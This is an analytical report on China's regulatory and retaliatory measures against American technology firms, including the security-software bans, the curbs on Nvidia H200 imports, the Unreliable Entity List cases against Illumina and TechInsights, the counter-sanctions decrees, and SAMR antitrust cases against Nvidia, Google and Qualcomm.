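In January 2026 Reuters and Bloomberg reported a broader, unpublished instruction from Beijing telling Chinese companies to stop using security software from some American and Israeli firms. Reuters, whose report the Times of Israel carried as *Beijing tells local firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software*, relied on two unnamed people and could not establish how many companies had received the notice.

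According to *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* (Lee, 2026), the directive, which Bloomberg saw, required companies to check whether they used any of the listed products and replace them with Chinese ones by the end of June. This goes further than the Micron decision, which concerned new purchases. The list included at least 16 suppliers, among them Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, CrowdStrike and Israel's Check Point. According to the directive, the suppliers had ties to intelligence agencies and their products could send sensitive data abroad, but it included no evidence.

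The worry has some basis. Security software needs access to almost everything on a network to protect it, and many of the people who write it used to work in intelligence. Washington removed Kaspersky's antivirus software from its agencies for much the same reason. Some of the suppliers had also accused China of hacking, which may have given Beijing another reason to exclude them.

Four of the companies, CrowdStrike, Recorded Future, SentinelOne and Claroty, told Bloomberg that they did not sell in China. Whoever drew up the list may have gathered well-known names without checking. Officials may also have wanted to keep these companies out in future, or to make a political point.

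The instruction may not have been retaliation for the US rule of 13 January on sales of Nvidia chips, although a timeline in SC Media places it days after the rule and describes it as Beijing's response. Bloomberg saw a notice from a securities regulator warning about Palo Alto Networks that was dated 19 December 2025, more than three weeks before the rule. The rule also loosened American restrictions, so it would have been an odd thing to retaliate against.

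On 6 August 2026 the CAC opened a formal review of Palo Alto Networks' products, citing the same two laws as in the Micron case. Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026) says the review is meant to protect critical infrastructure and prevent security risks. *China Opens Cybersecurity Review of Palo Alto Networks Products* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes potential risks for infrastructure customers and other foreign suppliers. Under the ordinary timetable the review would have ended in October or November, but the special procedure could extend it into 2027.

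The CAC announced the review one day after Beijing's package of countermeasures over American import bans, and the two may be connected. Officials had warned about the same company eight months earlier, so they could have planned the review for security reasons and then chosen a politically useful day to announce it.

### Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong

The largest reported restriction concerns Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running advanced AI models. Trump said in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the US government began reviewing export applications case by case. It approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. China then restricted imports of the chip.

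In early November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

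Kress confirmed the halt but not Beijing's role in it, and the evidence for that role still comes from Reuters' unnamed sources. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and included none in its forecast for the next quarter. Those sales were only about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter, so the halt may hurt Chinese developers more than it hurts Nvidia.

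The episode only partly fits the 2023 Mondaq analysis, which predicted that Beijing would spare products that were hard to replace. Chinese companies want H200s badly enough that Nvidia had hundreds of thousands of the chips waiting for them. Beijing held the chips back anyway, though it let some through to the largest buyers.

China did not need a published finding against Nvidia's chips to do any of this, because it could withhold import approvals. By October 2025, Chinese authorities and an industry group had alleged that Nvidia and Intel chips posed security risks, which both companies denied, but Reuters had found no regulatory action against either company on those grounds. Nvidia also faces a Chinese competition case.

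### Retaliation or replacement

China wants to depend less on American technology whatever Washington does, and an order to stop buying it serves that aim whether or not it is also meant as retaliation. When Chinese operators turned away from Micron, YMTC and CXMT gained customers they needed. The security-software instruction could also bring business to Chinese suppliers such as 360 Security Technology and Neusoft.

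American export controls make the two motives even harder to separate. Relying on a supplier is risky if Washington might cut off its deliveries, and Chinese law requires reviewers to consider that risk. After the October 2022 controls, an official could have decided that a telephone network should not depend on Micron, whether out of caution or a desire for revenge, and cited the same rule either way. DigiChina noted that the rules do not specify how much weight to give this risk, so Beijing can tighten or loosen access to its market as its politics require.

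Official statements are the best guide to motive, but only the June 2026 measures came with a clear one.

| Measure | Source of information | Who had to stop buying | Official link to an American act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron decision, May 2023 | Published announcement | Operators of critical information infrastructure | None |
| Security-software instruction, reported January 2026 | Leaked documents and unnamed sources | An unknown number of companies | None |
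| Ban on products of 46 US companies, June 2026 | Published order | Government purchasers | The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |
| Palo Alto Networks review, August 2026 | Published notice | Nobody yet, as the notice only opened a review | None |
| H200 import restrictions, reported November 2026 | Unnamed sources | Chinese companies seeking large imports | None |

Beijing's willingness to lift a restriction in exchange for an American concession would help show why it was imposed. A ban imposed purely as retaliation should be negotiable, while one meant to build up Chinese suppliers should outlast the dispute. The Micron ban was still in force more than two years later, when the company gave up selling chips for Chinese servers, which fits an effort to replace American suppliers. But Washington had also kept its own chip controls, so Beijing never had to decide whether to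 lift the ban in return for a concession on them.

It is also unclear whether the H200 restrictions were a response to the DeepSeek order. Reuters reported that the chips were being held in Hong Kong about two weeks after DHS published the order, and the restrictions directly concern AI. But their reported aim is to reduce dependence on American technology, and no official has mentioned DeepSeek in connection with them. A stockpile of 600,000 chips would also have taken time to build, so the restrictions may well have begun before 19 October.

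### What is left to ban in AI

A Finance Ministry order against OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious response to a ban on DeepSeek, would cost them no lawful sales because neither offers its chatbot in mainland China. Beijing might still issue one, since it has already targeted Lockheed Martin and several security companies that sell little or nothing in China. Such an order would be easy to understand and do China little harm, but it would put little pressure on Washington.

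Some Chinese developers use American models through the intermediaries that American agencies described in September. A crackdown by Beijing on that use would help the American companies. The US government has also restricted foreign access at times. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign users from two AI models, according to a weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen trade office. By early July the department had withdrawn an export-control order on Anthropic's core models, according to a later issue.

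Beijing could also bar its agencies from using American open-weight models, which would mirror the part of Mullin's order that covers copies of R1 in Virginia. But the American developers would lose no revenue, and Chinese agencies could use strong models from Alibaba and DeepSeek instead.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, gives Beijing a way to penalize companies that sell nothing in China. It makes overseas parties liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity and allows sanctions such as asset freezes when the consequences are grave, according to Laney Zhang's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). Previously, these provisions covered only harm to critical infrastructure. Beijing would need to accuse a company of something other than the US ban, because a US agency's decision not to buy DeepSeek is not an attack on Chinese networks.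 An AI company without a Chinese business may also have few assets there to freeze.

Beijing has more leverage in hardware, because Nvidia still wants to sell to China and Micron sells memory there for cars and phones. But refusing more American chips would also hurt Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, especially now that the US rule of 16 November has made it harder for them to rent computing power abroad.

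## Blacklists and sanctions laws: from the Huawei dispute to the Illumina ban

Micron lost business because Chinese authorities told its customers to stop buying. The Unreliable Entity List lets the Commerce Ministry penalise a foreign company directly. Beijing announced the list as a threat in 2019 but put no one on it for more than three years. By 2025 it was adding names every few months.

### A threat made over Huawei

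China announced its Unreliable Entity List on 31 May 2019, according to Tang's *Navigating Chinese Unreliable Entity List* (2020). The United States had put Huawei on its own Entity List earlier that month. WilmerHale's *China's MOFCOM Promulgated the Provisions on the Unreliable Entities List* (2020) describes the Chinese list as a countermeasure to US export-control enforcement, particularly against Huawei. A supplier that cut off Huawei to comply with US rules now risked a penalty in China.

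The ministry issued rules for the list on 19 September 2020 but named no companies. In February 2023 it made its first listings, adding two American arms makers but no suppliers that had dropped Huawei. The list may still have influenced those suppliers in the meantime, since a company deciding how strictly to apply American rules had to consider what Beijing might do, but outsiders can't measure that effect.

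### How a company gets on the list and off it

The Commerce Ministry's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) give two grounds for listing a foreign company, organisation or person. The first is endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The second is cutting off normal dealings with a Chinese company or discriminating against it, if this violates normal market principles and seriously damages the Chinese company. A group of central government departments, known as the working mechanism and with its office in the Commerce Ministry, decides whom to list.

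The working mechanism can announce an investigation, during which the company may defend itself. If the mechanism considers the facts clear, it can list the company without an investigation. In both cases it must take into account the danger to China, the damage to Chinese companies and whether the foreign company followed internationally accepted trade rules. The rules make no exception for a company that was obeying its own government.

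Suppose the American cloud company that drops DeepSeek's models to reassure nervous customers also sells software in China. Officials in Beijing could call its decision discrimination against DeepSeek. The company would answer that market principles allow it to stop offering a product its customers no longer want. Officials would also struggle to show serious damage if the company had been running downloaded weights and paying DeepSeek nothing. But they could avoid both problems by using the first ground, which doesn't require damage to any particular company and leaves "development interests" undefined.

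Officials can restrict or ban the company's imports and exports involving China and its investments there. They can also refuse entry to its staff, cancel their work and residence permits, and impose a fine, for which the rules set no maximum. The list of penalties in the ministry's regulation ends with a catch-all, "other necessary measures", the same phrase the ministry used about DeepSeek.

A listing notice may give the company a deadline to correct its behaviour, in which case the penalties don't apply until the deadline passes. If the company corrects its behaviour in time and undoes the consequences, the working mechanism must remove it from the list. Otherwise the company can apply for removal, but officials have discretion to refuse. The rules set no time limit for an answer and mention no appeal. Chinese customers that need to trade with a banned company can apply for permission,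 an exception that became important for Illumina.

### Illumina

Illumina, based in San Diego, makes DNA sequencers, which are machines that read genetic code, and the chemicals and other supplies they use. The Commerce Ministry put it on the list on 4 February 2025, together with PVH, the clothing company that owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger. Fierce Biotech's *Illumina posts mixed earnings report while dealing with China tariff fallout* reported that Illumina's share price fell about 13% that week. The company also published its annual results that week, so the listing may not explain the whole fall.

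One possible reason China chose Illumina is the company's lobbying over US government purchasing. Yicai Global's *Illumina is on China's Unreliable Entity List* reports that Illumina had lobbied the US Congress on the Biosecure Act, a bill to keep certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers, some of them Illumina's competitors, out of federally funded work. In a statement of 10 February 2025, Illumina said it had already met the ministry, welcomed fair competition and opposed "actions that restrict lawful competition". That wording looks like a response to a complaint about its lobbying, although the statement doesn't mention the bill.

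The listing brought no trade ban at first, but on 4 March the ministry told Illumina that it could no longer export sequencers to China. Washington had just doubled its tariff on all Chinese imports to 20%, as MedTech Dive noted, and Bloomberg's *Illumina Says China Removes Ban on Importing DNA Sequencers* (2025) describes the ban as part of a wave of measures in retaliation for new tariffs. Illumina's place on the list seems to have made it a convenient target a month later in an unrelated dispute over tariffs.

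*The Ministry of Commerce prohibits Illumina from exporting gene sequencers to China* (Qiao, 2025) reports that the ban covered the machines but did not mention consumables. This spared Chinese laboratories, whose Illumina machines would have been of little use without supplies. It also spared the larger part of Illumina's business. In 2025, the company earned $3.2 billion worldwide from consumables and $482 million from instruments. Investors expected Chinese competitors to benefit, and shares in MGI and BGI, two Shenzhen genomics companies, rose sharply on the day of the ban.

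Illumina reported $243 million in revenue from Greater China (mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan) for 2025, about 21% or $65 million less than in 2024. The company blamed the fall mainly on the listing. Its total revenue from sequencing and related products was $4.34 billion, almost unchanged from 2024, and Greater China accounted for less than 6% of it. At a conference in January 2026, the chief executive, Jacob Thaysen, said that sales outside China made up 97% of revenue, according to Fierce Biotech's *Illumina working China path through its export troubles*. That would put China's share at only 3%, but he may have meant mainland China alone, or a more recent period.

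Illumina also cut costs by an extra $100 million in 2025, partly by reducing its workforce. It attributed the cuts to both the expected loss of income from China and uncertainty over US government funding for medical research, so they can't be attributed to the ban alone.

### What the truce lifted and what it left

The ban on sequencers lasted eight months. On 5 November 2025, after the truce between Trump and Xi, the Commerce Ministry said the ban would end on 10 November. However, Illumina was still on the list when it published its annual results in early 2026, and the ministry must still approve each sale of an instrument to a Chinese customer.

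The dates may explain this half-measure. Under the truce, Beijing promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken against the United States since 4 March 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China drops non-tariff retaliation to honor U.S. deal*. The ban on sequencers dated from that day, but the listing was a month older, so the promise didn't cover it. Intentionally or not, Beijing kept a say over every Illumina sequencer sold in China.

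Other companies did better. Beijing ended its measures against ten American companies added to the list on 4 March and suspended those against 11 added on 4 April. This followed American policy, as Washington had dropped the tariff that prompted the March measures but only paused the one that prompted the April measures. The ministry treated these companies largely as bargaining chips, and they did not have to change their conduct for the penalties to stop.

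Illumina's position could soon worsen. On 28 October 2026, nine days after it published the DeepSeek order, DHS banned imports from BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and a third genomics company over alleged forced labour. The next day, two Chinese ministries promised "necessary measures" to protect the companies (Ma, 2026, *China opposes US blacklisting of three Chinese firms*). Beijing could respond by approving fewer Illumina sales without announcing it.

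### TechInsights

TechInsights, a Canadian company, takes electronic devices apart to find out how manufacturers built them. From 2023 it helped reveal details of Huawei's chips that Huawei had tried to keep secret, including its continued reliance on foreign technology, according to Bloomberg's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). TechInsights was among those that found chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor, despite American restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* reports that TSMC faced a possible fine of $1 billion as a result.

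The ministry listed TechInsights and nine of its subsidiaries on 9 October 2025. It banned people and organisations in China from doing business or cooperating with them, and particularly from giving them data or sensitive information. The notice also covered other companies, including Dedrone, the drone company that China's Finance Ministry later excluded from government purchasing.

The Commerce Ministry gave three reasons for the whole group: military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China, and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which reasons applied to which company, but only the last fits TechInsights' published work on Huawei well. The ministry may also have chosen the day to respond to Washington, which had added more Chinese companies to its Entity List the day before. The ministry had protested those additions, but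 it could hardly have investigated TechInsights overnight, so it probably had the company in mind already.

TechInsights can still buy a Huawei phone outside China and take it apart, but the ban makes it harder for the company to get information from Chinese engineers and suppliers. The company also loses any Chinese customers, who can no longer use its research.

In the same statement, the ministry said it used the list prudently against "only a very small number" of foreign entities. But it had added at least 45 names between February and October 2025, including subsidiaries and the 22 that Global Trade Alert's *Inclusion of 22 foreign commercial entities to Unreliable Entity List* reports for October. That is few compared with the number of foreign companies in China, but far more than in the list's early years.

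### The sanctions law

The list is based on the National Security Law and the Foreign Trade Law, a revised version of which took effect in March 2026. The ministry also cites the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021, which gives other departments their own powers.

In March 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed rules for applying the sanctions law. The rules let departments act when a foreign state breaks international law and uses "various pretexts" or its own laws to contain and suppress China, and takes discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations. Departments may also act when a foreign state, organisation or person carries out, assists or supports acts that endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests. They can then put the organisations and people involved, and others connected with them, on a list for countermeasures.

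The Commerce Ministry's October statement on DeepSeek is close to the wording of these rules. Its charge of "suppression and containment" uses the same two verbs in the opposite order. Officials probably wrote both documents in the ordinary language of Chinese diplomacy, which has included these verbs for years, though the ministry could have been preparing a legal case.

Possible countermeasures include refusing visas and freezing property in China. Under the 2025 rules, that property includes cash, shares, unpaid bills and intellectual property such as patents and trademarks. An American AI company with no office or bank account in China could therefore still have property frozen if it has registered its name or inventions there. According to CISTEC, officials can also bar a company, including a foreign one, from trade, government contracts and exchanges of data if it fails to comply with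 countermeasures against someone else.

The sanctions law also lets Chinese companies sue. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes two such lawsuits by Haiyue, a state-controlled energy company. In July 2023 Haiyue sent about $40 million through two American banks to a Hong Kong oil trader, but the payments never arrived. The US Treasury sanctioned the trader in February 2024, alleging it was a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the banks told Haiyue they had frozen the money or released it to the Treasury. In February and March 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries for the $40 million plus interest. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases but had not decided them when the law firm wrote.

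The US government had not sanctioned Haiyue itself. If Haiyue's claims succeed, a Chinese company will be able to recover money from an American company's Chinese subsidiary because the parent obeyed American law. The Chinese government would not have to announce any countermeasure.

### Blocking orders

The blocking rules of January 2021, by contrast, let the Commerce Ministry forbid people and companies in China to comply with a foreign law that wrongly applies outside its own country. As Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* explains, the rules concern foreign measures that stop Chinese parties from trading normally with third countries. A typical case is an American rule that punishes a Chinese refinery for buying Iranian oil.

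The ministry did not use these rules for more than five years. Its first order under them, on 2 May 2026, covered American sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. Under the order, the sanctions "shall not be recognized, enforced, or complied with", in the law firm Fangda's translation. The order also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

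An American bank's subsidiary in Shanghai that holds an account for one of the refineries therefore breaks Chinese law if it freezes the account, as Washington requires, and risks US penalties if it doesn't. Caixin Global's *Inside China's Evolving Anti-Sanctions Playbook* (2026) mentions separating the businesses, applying for exemptions and going to court as ways to cope. Morrison Foerster notes media reports that Trump, after his visit to China that May, was considering lifting the sanctions. The order may have contributed to this, but so may the many other issues the two leaders had to discuss.

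In April 2026 the State Council added two regulations. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), they mostly organise and expand existing tools. Decree 834, dated 7 April, protects industrial supply chains. It allows trade limits, special charges and entry bans against foreigners whose discriminatory conduct seriously threatens those chains.

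Decree 835, of 13 April, covers foreign claims of jurisdiction more broadly than the blocking rules do. Officials consider whether a measure breaks international law, whether the conduct it regulates has an appropriate connection to the foreign country, and whether it harms Chinese interests, according to the text in Sinocism's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026). Once they find a measure improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so, though Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for an exception. Foreign organisations and people that promote or take part in the measure can be placed on a new Malicious Entity List. The consequences include frozen assets, entry bans and limits on business with Chinese companies, according to the law firm Han Kun.

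Beijing used Decree 835 within five weeks, but against the European Union. The European Commission was investigating whether Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, had received unfair subsidies, and reportedly demanded extensive records from Chinese banks. On 15 May the Chinese authorities forbade anyone in China to help the investigation. On 19 August they issued a second decision on European subsidy investigations, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*. In both cases Brussels had sought to regulate conduct or obtain records in China.

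### Which companies these laws could reach

The DeepSeek order fits some of these laws much better than others because it mainly governs what American agencies may buy and use at home.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Fit with the DeepSeek order |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List, 2020 | Harm to China's interests, or cutting off or discriminating against a Chinese company | Good for a company that drops DeepSeek or helped the case against it |
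| Blocking rules, 2021 | A foreign law that wrongly stops Chinese parties from trading with third countries | Poor, because the order doesn't regulate such trade |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, 2021 | Discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organisations | Good for officials behind the order, possible for companies that carry it out |
| Decree 834, 2026 | Discriminatory conduct that seriously threatens Chinese supply chains | Poor, though the November chip rule fits well |
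| Decree 835, 2026 | A foreign claim of jurisdiction over conduct with too little connection to that country | Poor, except where the order affects a contractor's work in China |

China could put the small company that sells search software to the Department of Agriculture on the Unreliable Entity List, because the first ground for listing covers almost anyone. DeepSeek might also sue the company under the sanctions law for replacing R1. But the company never paid DeepSeek, so the damages would be close to zero, and a Chinese court could not easily collect them because the company has no property in China.

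A large contractor with business in both countries is much more exposed. It might sell computers to American agencies and Chinese hospitals, and have programmers in Shanghai working on a federal contract that forbids them to use DeepSeek for that work. The Chinese authorities could argue that Washington was regulating what people in Shanghai may do, and that Decree 835 therefore applied. The contractor could fairly answer that a customer may set conditions for its own projects wherever the work takes place. It might still prefer to move the work to another country rather than test that argument in a Chinese court.

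OpenAI and Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling their models, and American officials then took up the complaint. Neither company wrote the order, and both would deny carrying out anyone's sanctions. The security firm whose study of the iPhone app Mullin cited also gave Washington evidence. The ministry accused TechInsights and the others of having "assisted foreign governments in suppressing Chinese enterprises", a charge that would fit any of these three companies. As far as public announcements show, the ministry has never made this charge against a company over DeepSeek.

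Listing OpenAI or Anthropic would cost them few sales, for the same reason that a purchasing ban would. It could still keep their staff out of China, freeze their trademarks there or stop them from buying Chinese-made equipment for data centres, although they could probably buy much of that through intermediaries. China would lose little by listing them. Listing a company such as Illumina does the company more damage but also takes useful products away from Chinese customers, which is presumably why the ministry left consumables out of the ban.

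Beijing soon had an easy chance to use the unreliable entity list in the AI dispute and did not take it. The year-long suspension of the April 2025 measures against 11 American entities was due to end on 10 November 2026, three weeks after the threat over DeepSeek. The ministry could have let the penalties resume, but it extended the suspension by two months to carry out an agreement from the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). A full-year extension would have been a stronger sign of goodwill. The ministry must decide again in January 2027, and it could then let the penalties resume without mentioning DeepSeek.

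## Competition cases against Qualcomm, Nvidia and Google

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces China's competition law and is separate from the Commerce Ministry, can bring a case against a foreign company that is not on the ministry's lists. Between December 2024 and October 2025, SAMR opened investigations into Nvidia, Google and Qualcomm. The White House said in November 2025 that China had promised to end its cases against American chip companies, but the case against Nvidia was still open in early December 2026.

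### Approval for mergers outside China

China's Anti-Monopoly Law requires companies of any nationality to get SAMR's approval before they complete a merger if their turnover exceeds set thresholds. A chip maker in California that wants to buy one in the Netherlands needs this approval if both sell enough in China. SAMR may attach conditions to its approval and punish the companies if they later break them, as JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025) explains.

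SAMR can also review a deal below the thresholds if it has evidence that the deal could harm competition. A company that goes ahead without approval risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual sales, according to Caixin Global's *Qualcomm Admits Closing Autotalks Deal Without Approval as China Opens Antitrust Probe* (2025). Even after a deal closes, a government agency may make the buyer sell what it bought, as Qualcomm (2026) warns its investors.

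In 2018 Qualcomm, an American company that makes chips for phones, cars and other devices, gave up a large planned purchase of NXP, a Dutch chip maker, because China had not approved it. The US and China had begun their tariff war that year, so a political motive is plausible, but it is hard to prove. Purchase agreements normally have a deadline, and a regulator can end a deal by letting the deadline pass, without publishing a decision that others could examine.

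Qualcomm faces this risk repeatedly because it grows by buying other companies. It acquired eight businesses in the nine months to late June 2026, and in July it bought Modular, an AI software company, for about $3.1 billion. Some of these deals may not have needed Chinese approval. Qualcomm told investors that continued strain between the US and China could "severely" affect its ability to complete any deals that do need it.

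### Nvidia and the Mellanox conditions

In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together, for $6.9 billion. China's approval was the last major one it needed. SAMR approved the deal that April with seven conditions, two of them secret, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*, a Reuters report from December 2026. EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* reports that the five public ones cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and the protection of information. Among other things, Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms.

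American law soon made that promise very hard to keep. In August 2022, the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China, and Nvidia offered weaker products there instead. To treat Chinese customers the same as others, Nvidia would have had to break American law or stop selling its best chips to everyone else.

SAMR opened its investigation of Nvidia in December 2024, the same month that Washington tightened its chip controls. On 15 September 2025, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the competition law. The announcement was one sentence long, according to AP's *Nvidia Results*, and Calcalist noted that it did not specify the violation. Nvidia replied that it complied with the law "in all respects".

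Nvidia gave the fullest public explanation of the finding in a May 2026 filing. According to the company, the finding treats its compliance with American export controls as unfair discrimination against Chinese customers, in breach of the Mellanox terms. Nvidia has an interest in presenting itself as caught between two governments, but its account is consistent with the public condition on supply. The suppliers that dropped Huawei in 2019 faced a similar conflict.

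By 3 December 2026, SAMR had not announced a final finding. Nvidia has been able to ask for the conditions to end since April, but they remain binding until SAMR formally lifts them. Nvidia expects that it could face fines, limits on its business in China or orders concerning its networking products if the final finding goes against it.

One of the conditions may have had little to do with competition. On 2 December John Moolenaar, the House committee chairman who co-wrote the report on Chinese AI models, said that to win approval for Mellanox, Nvidia had agreed not to move critical technology to the United States. He cited a closed-door interview with Nvidia's general counsel. Moolenaar did not name the technology or say whether the promise still holds, and Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters could not determine whether this was one of the two secret conditions. If he is right, Beijing used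 a merger review to influence where an American company keeps its technology, which is hard to explain as protecting Chinese buyers.

### Google and Android

SAMR opened its Google case in February 2025. The investigation centred on the dominance of Android, Google's phone operating system, and the effect on Chinese phone makers that use it, such as Oppo and Xiaomi. By 18 September SAMR had decided to end the case, according to a Financial Times report citing two people briefed on the decision. OODA Loop's *China drops Google antitrust probe during US trade talks* excerpts the report.

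The newspaper reported the case's new status as *zhongzhi*, which it translated as "terminated". But 终止 (terminate) and 中止 (suspend) are both pronounced *zhongzhi*, and the Anti-Monopoly Law provides for both. SAMR may suspend an investigation when a company promises to change its conduct, and may resume it if the company breaks the promise. The newspaper's sources may have made clear which word they meant, but readers can't check this from the English report.

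SAMR had not formally told Google of the decision when the report appeared, according to Invezz's *China halts Google antitrust probe, turns spotlight on Nvidia* (2025). It is unclear whether the agency ever announced the decision publicly. An AI-generated digest on Caixin Global's site still described Google as under investigation in mid-October, though it may have been out of date.

### Qualcomm and Autotalks

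Autotalks is an Israeli company whose chips let cars exchange messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment. Qualcomm announced in May 2023 that it would buy the company, and regulators in several countries objected or asked questions before SAMR did. In August 2023 the European Commission took up the deal at the request of Spain's competition authority. The Commission can review some mergers below its own thresholds (CNMC, 2023). Britain's competition authority opened an inquiry in February 2024. In the United States, FTC staff feared that the deal might harm competition in these chips.

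On 12 March 2024 SAMR told Qualcomm in writing to submit its purchase of Autotalks for review and not to complete it. The deal was below the usual thresholds, but SAMR had evidence that it could harm competition, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator says probe into Qualcomm a routine law enforcement* (2025). On 14 March Qualcomm replied that it was abandoning the purchase. It gave Britain similar assurances on 15 and 22 March, as the CMA's *Qualcomm Incorporated / Autotalks Ltd merger inquiry* records.

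Qualcomm bought Autotalks anyway in June 2025. It did not inform SAMR, which opened an investigation on 10 October and said two days later that the company had acknowledged the facts. Caixin Global put the maximum fine at $1.78 billion, or 10% of Qualcomm's 2024 revenue from China. Qualcomm made a profit of $2.0 billion in the quarter that ended in June 2026, enough to cover that fine. Wider trouble in China would be much more dangerous, because 46% of the company's 2024 revenue came from there.

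The Autotalks case has no confirmed result. It is unclear whether SAMR was still pursuing it in early December 2026 or had suspended or closed it without an announcement.

### Evidence of retaliation

Each case coincided with a dispute or negotiation with Washington.

| Case | Legal claim | American measures or talks at the time | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm and NXP, 2018 | Deal needed approval | The tariff war began that year | Qualcomm abandoned the deal in 2018 |
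| Nvidia and Mellanox, opened December 2024 | Breach of merger conditions | New US chip controls the same month, and trade talks at the time of the preliminary finding | No final finding |
| Google, opened February 2025 | Dominance of Android | A new US tariff the same month, and trade talks when SAMR reportedly dropped the case | Reportedly ended |
| Qualcomm and Autotalks, opened October 2025 | Completion without approval | New Entity List additions two days earlier, and a Trump–Xi meeting later that month | No confirmed result |

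The timing of the cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were so many American measures and trade talks in 2025 that a case opened on almost any day would have been close to one. Some of the timing is still hard to attribute to chance. SAMR announced its finding against Nvidia just before negotiators started a second day of talks in Madrid, according to Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025). SAMR opened the Autotalks case the day after Beijing announced sweeping new controls on rare earths and blacklisted TechInsights.

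The delays before SAMR acted also suggest that politics influenced the timing. Washington had restricted Nvidia's best chips more than two years before SAMR opened its case, and any large Chinese customer could have complained about the weaker ones. The four-month delay in the Autotalks case is less suspicious, since that is not long for an agency to prepare a case.

News organisations generally saw the cases as political. Fortune (2025) reported that many observers saw the Nvidia finding as a sign of China's displeasure with American chip restrictions, and Taipei Times (2025) described both governments as seeking leverage when SAMR opened the Autotalks case. These are informed guesses about motive. Investors seem to have worried less about the Autotalks case than about Trump's tariff threat. Bloomberg's *China Opens Antitrust Probe of Qualcomm’s Autotalks Deal* (2025) noted that Qualcomm's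 shares had barely moved in early New York trading after the news. They fell more than 5% that day after Trump threatened higher tariffs on China and said he might cancel his meeting with Xi.

The best evidence of a political motive is that SAMR reportedly dropped the Google case during negotiations, three days after the Nvidia finding and a day before a planned call between Trump and Xi. Bloomberg's *China Drops Google Probe During US Trade Talks, FT Says* (2025) suggested that this could be a peace offering. Officials might have ended the case because it was weak, but then the timing would be an unlikely coincidence.

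The November 2025 truce linked competition cases and trade more openly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists among China's commitments an end to "retaliation" against American chip makers and a promise to "terminate its various investigations" of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including competition cases. This is the American account, and the Nvidia case remained open more than a year later. Beijing may never have accepted the commitment in those terms, or it may have decided to keep the case in reserve.

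However, a government can bargain over a measure it adopted for good reasons. Under the same truce, Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and few American officials would accept this as proof that the rule had never been about security. Likewise, China's willingness to drop a competition case as part of a deal is poor evidence that the company did nothing wrong.

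### The legal merits

SAMR's strongest case was against Qualcomm. The agency had told the company in writing not to complete the purchase, and Qualcomm completed it after saying that it would not. US officials had also worried about the deal's effect on competition. When Qualcomm dropped it in 2024, the head of the FTC's competition bureau called the decision "a win for car buyers". SAMR would have had grounds to investigate even without a trade dispute, but the date it chose makes it hard to accept its description of the case as "routine".

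A Chinese regulator could also reasonably investigate Google's power over phone makers such as Oppo and Xiaomi, since the European Commission had fined Google in 2018 over its restrictions on makers of Android phones. But SAMR never published its evidence, and if the case did end in September 2025, outsiders may never learn how strong it was.

The Nvidia case is harder to judge. Other competition authorities also worry about the company's power. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department has spent years investigating Nvidia's practices and is also reviewing its acquisition of Hugging Face. Those inquiries don't support SAMR's apparent charge that Nvidia sold worse chips in China than elsewhere. Nvidia did do that, and the Mellanox terms may well forbid it. But Nvidia wanted to sell its better chips to Chinese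 customers, and the US government stopped it. Punishing the company would enforce the wording of the condition but wouldn't get those customers better chips.

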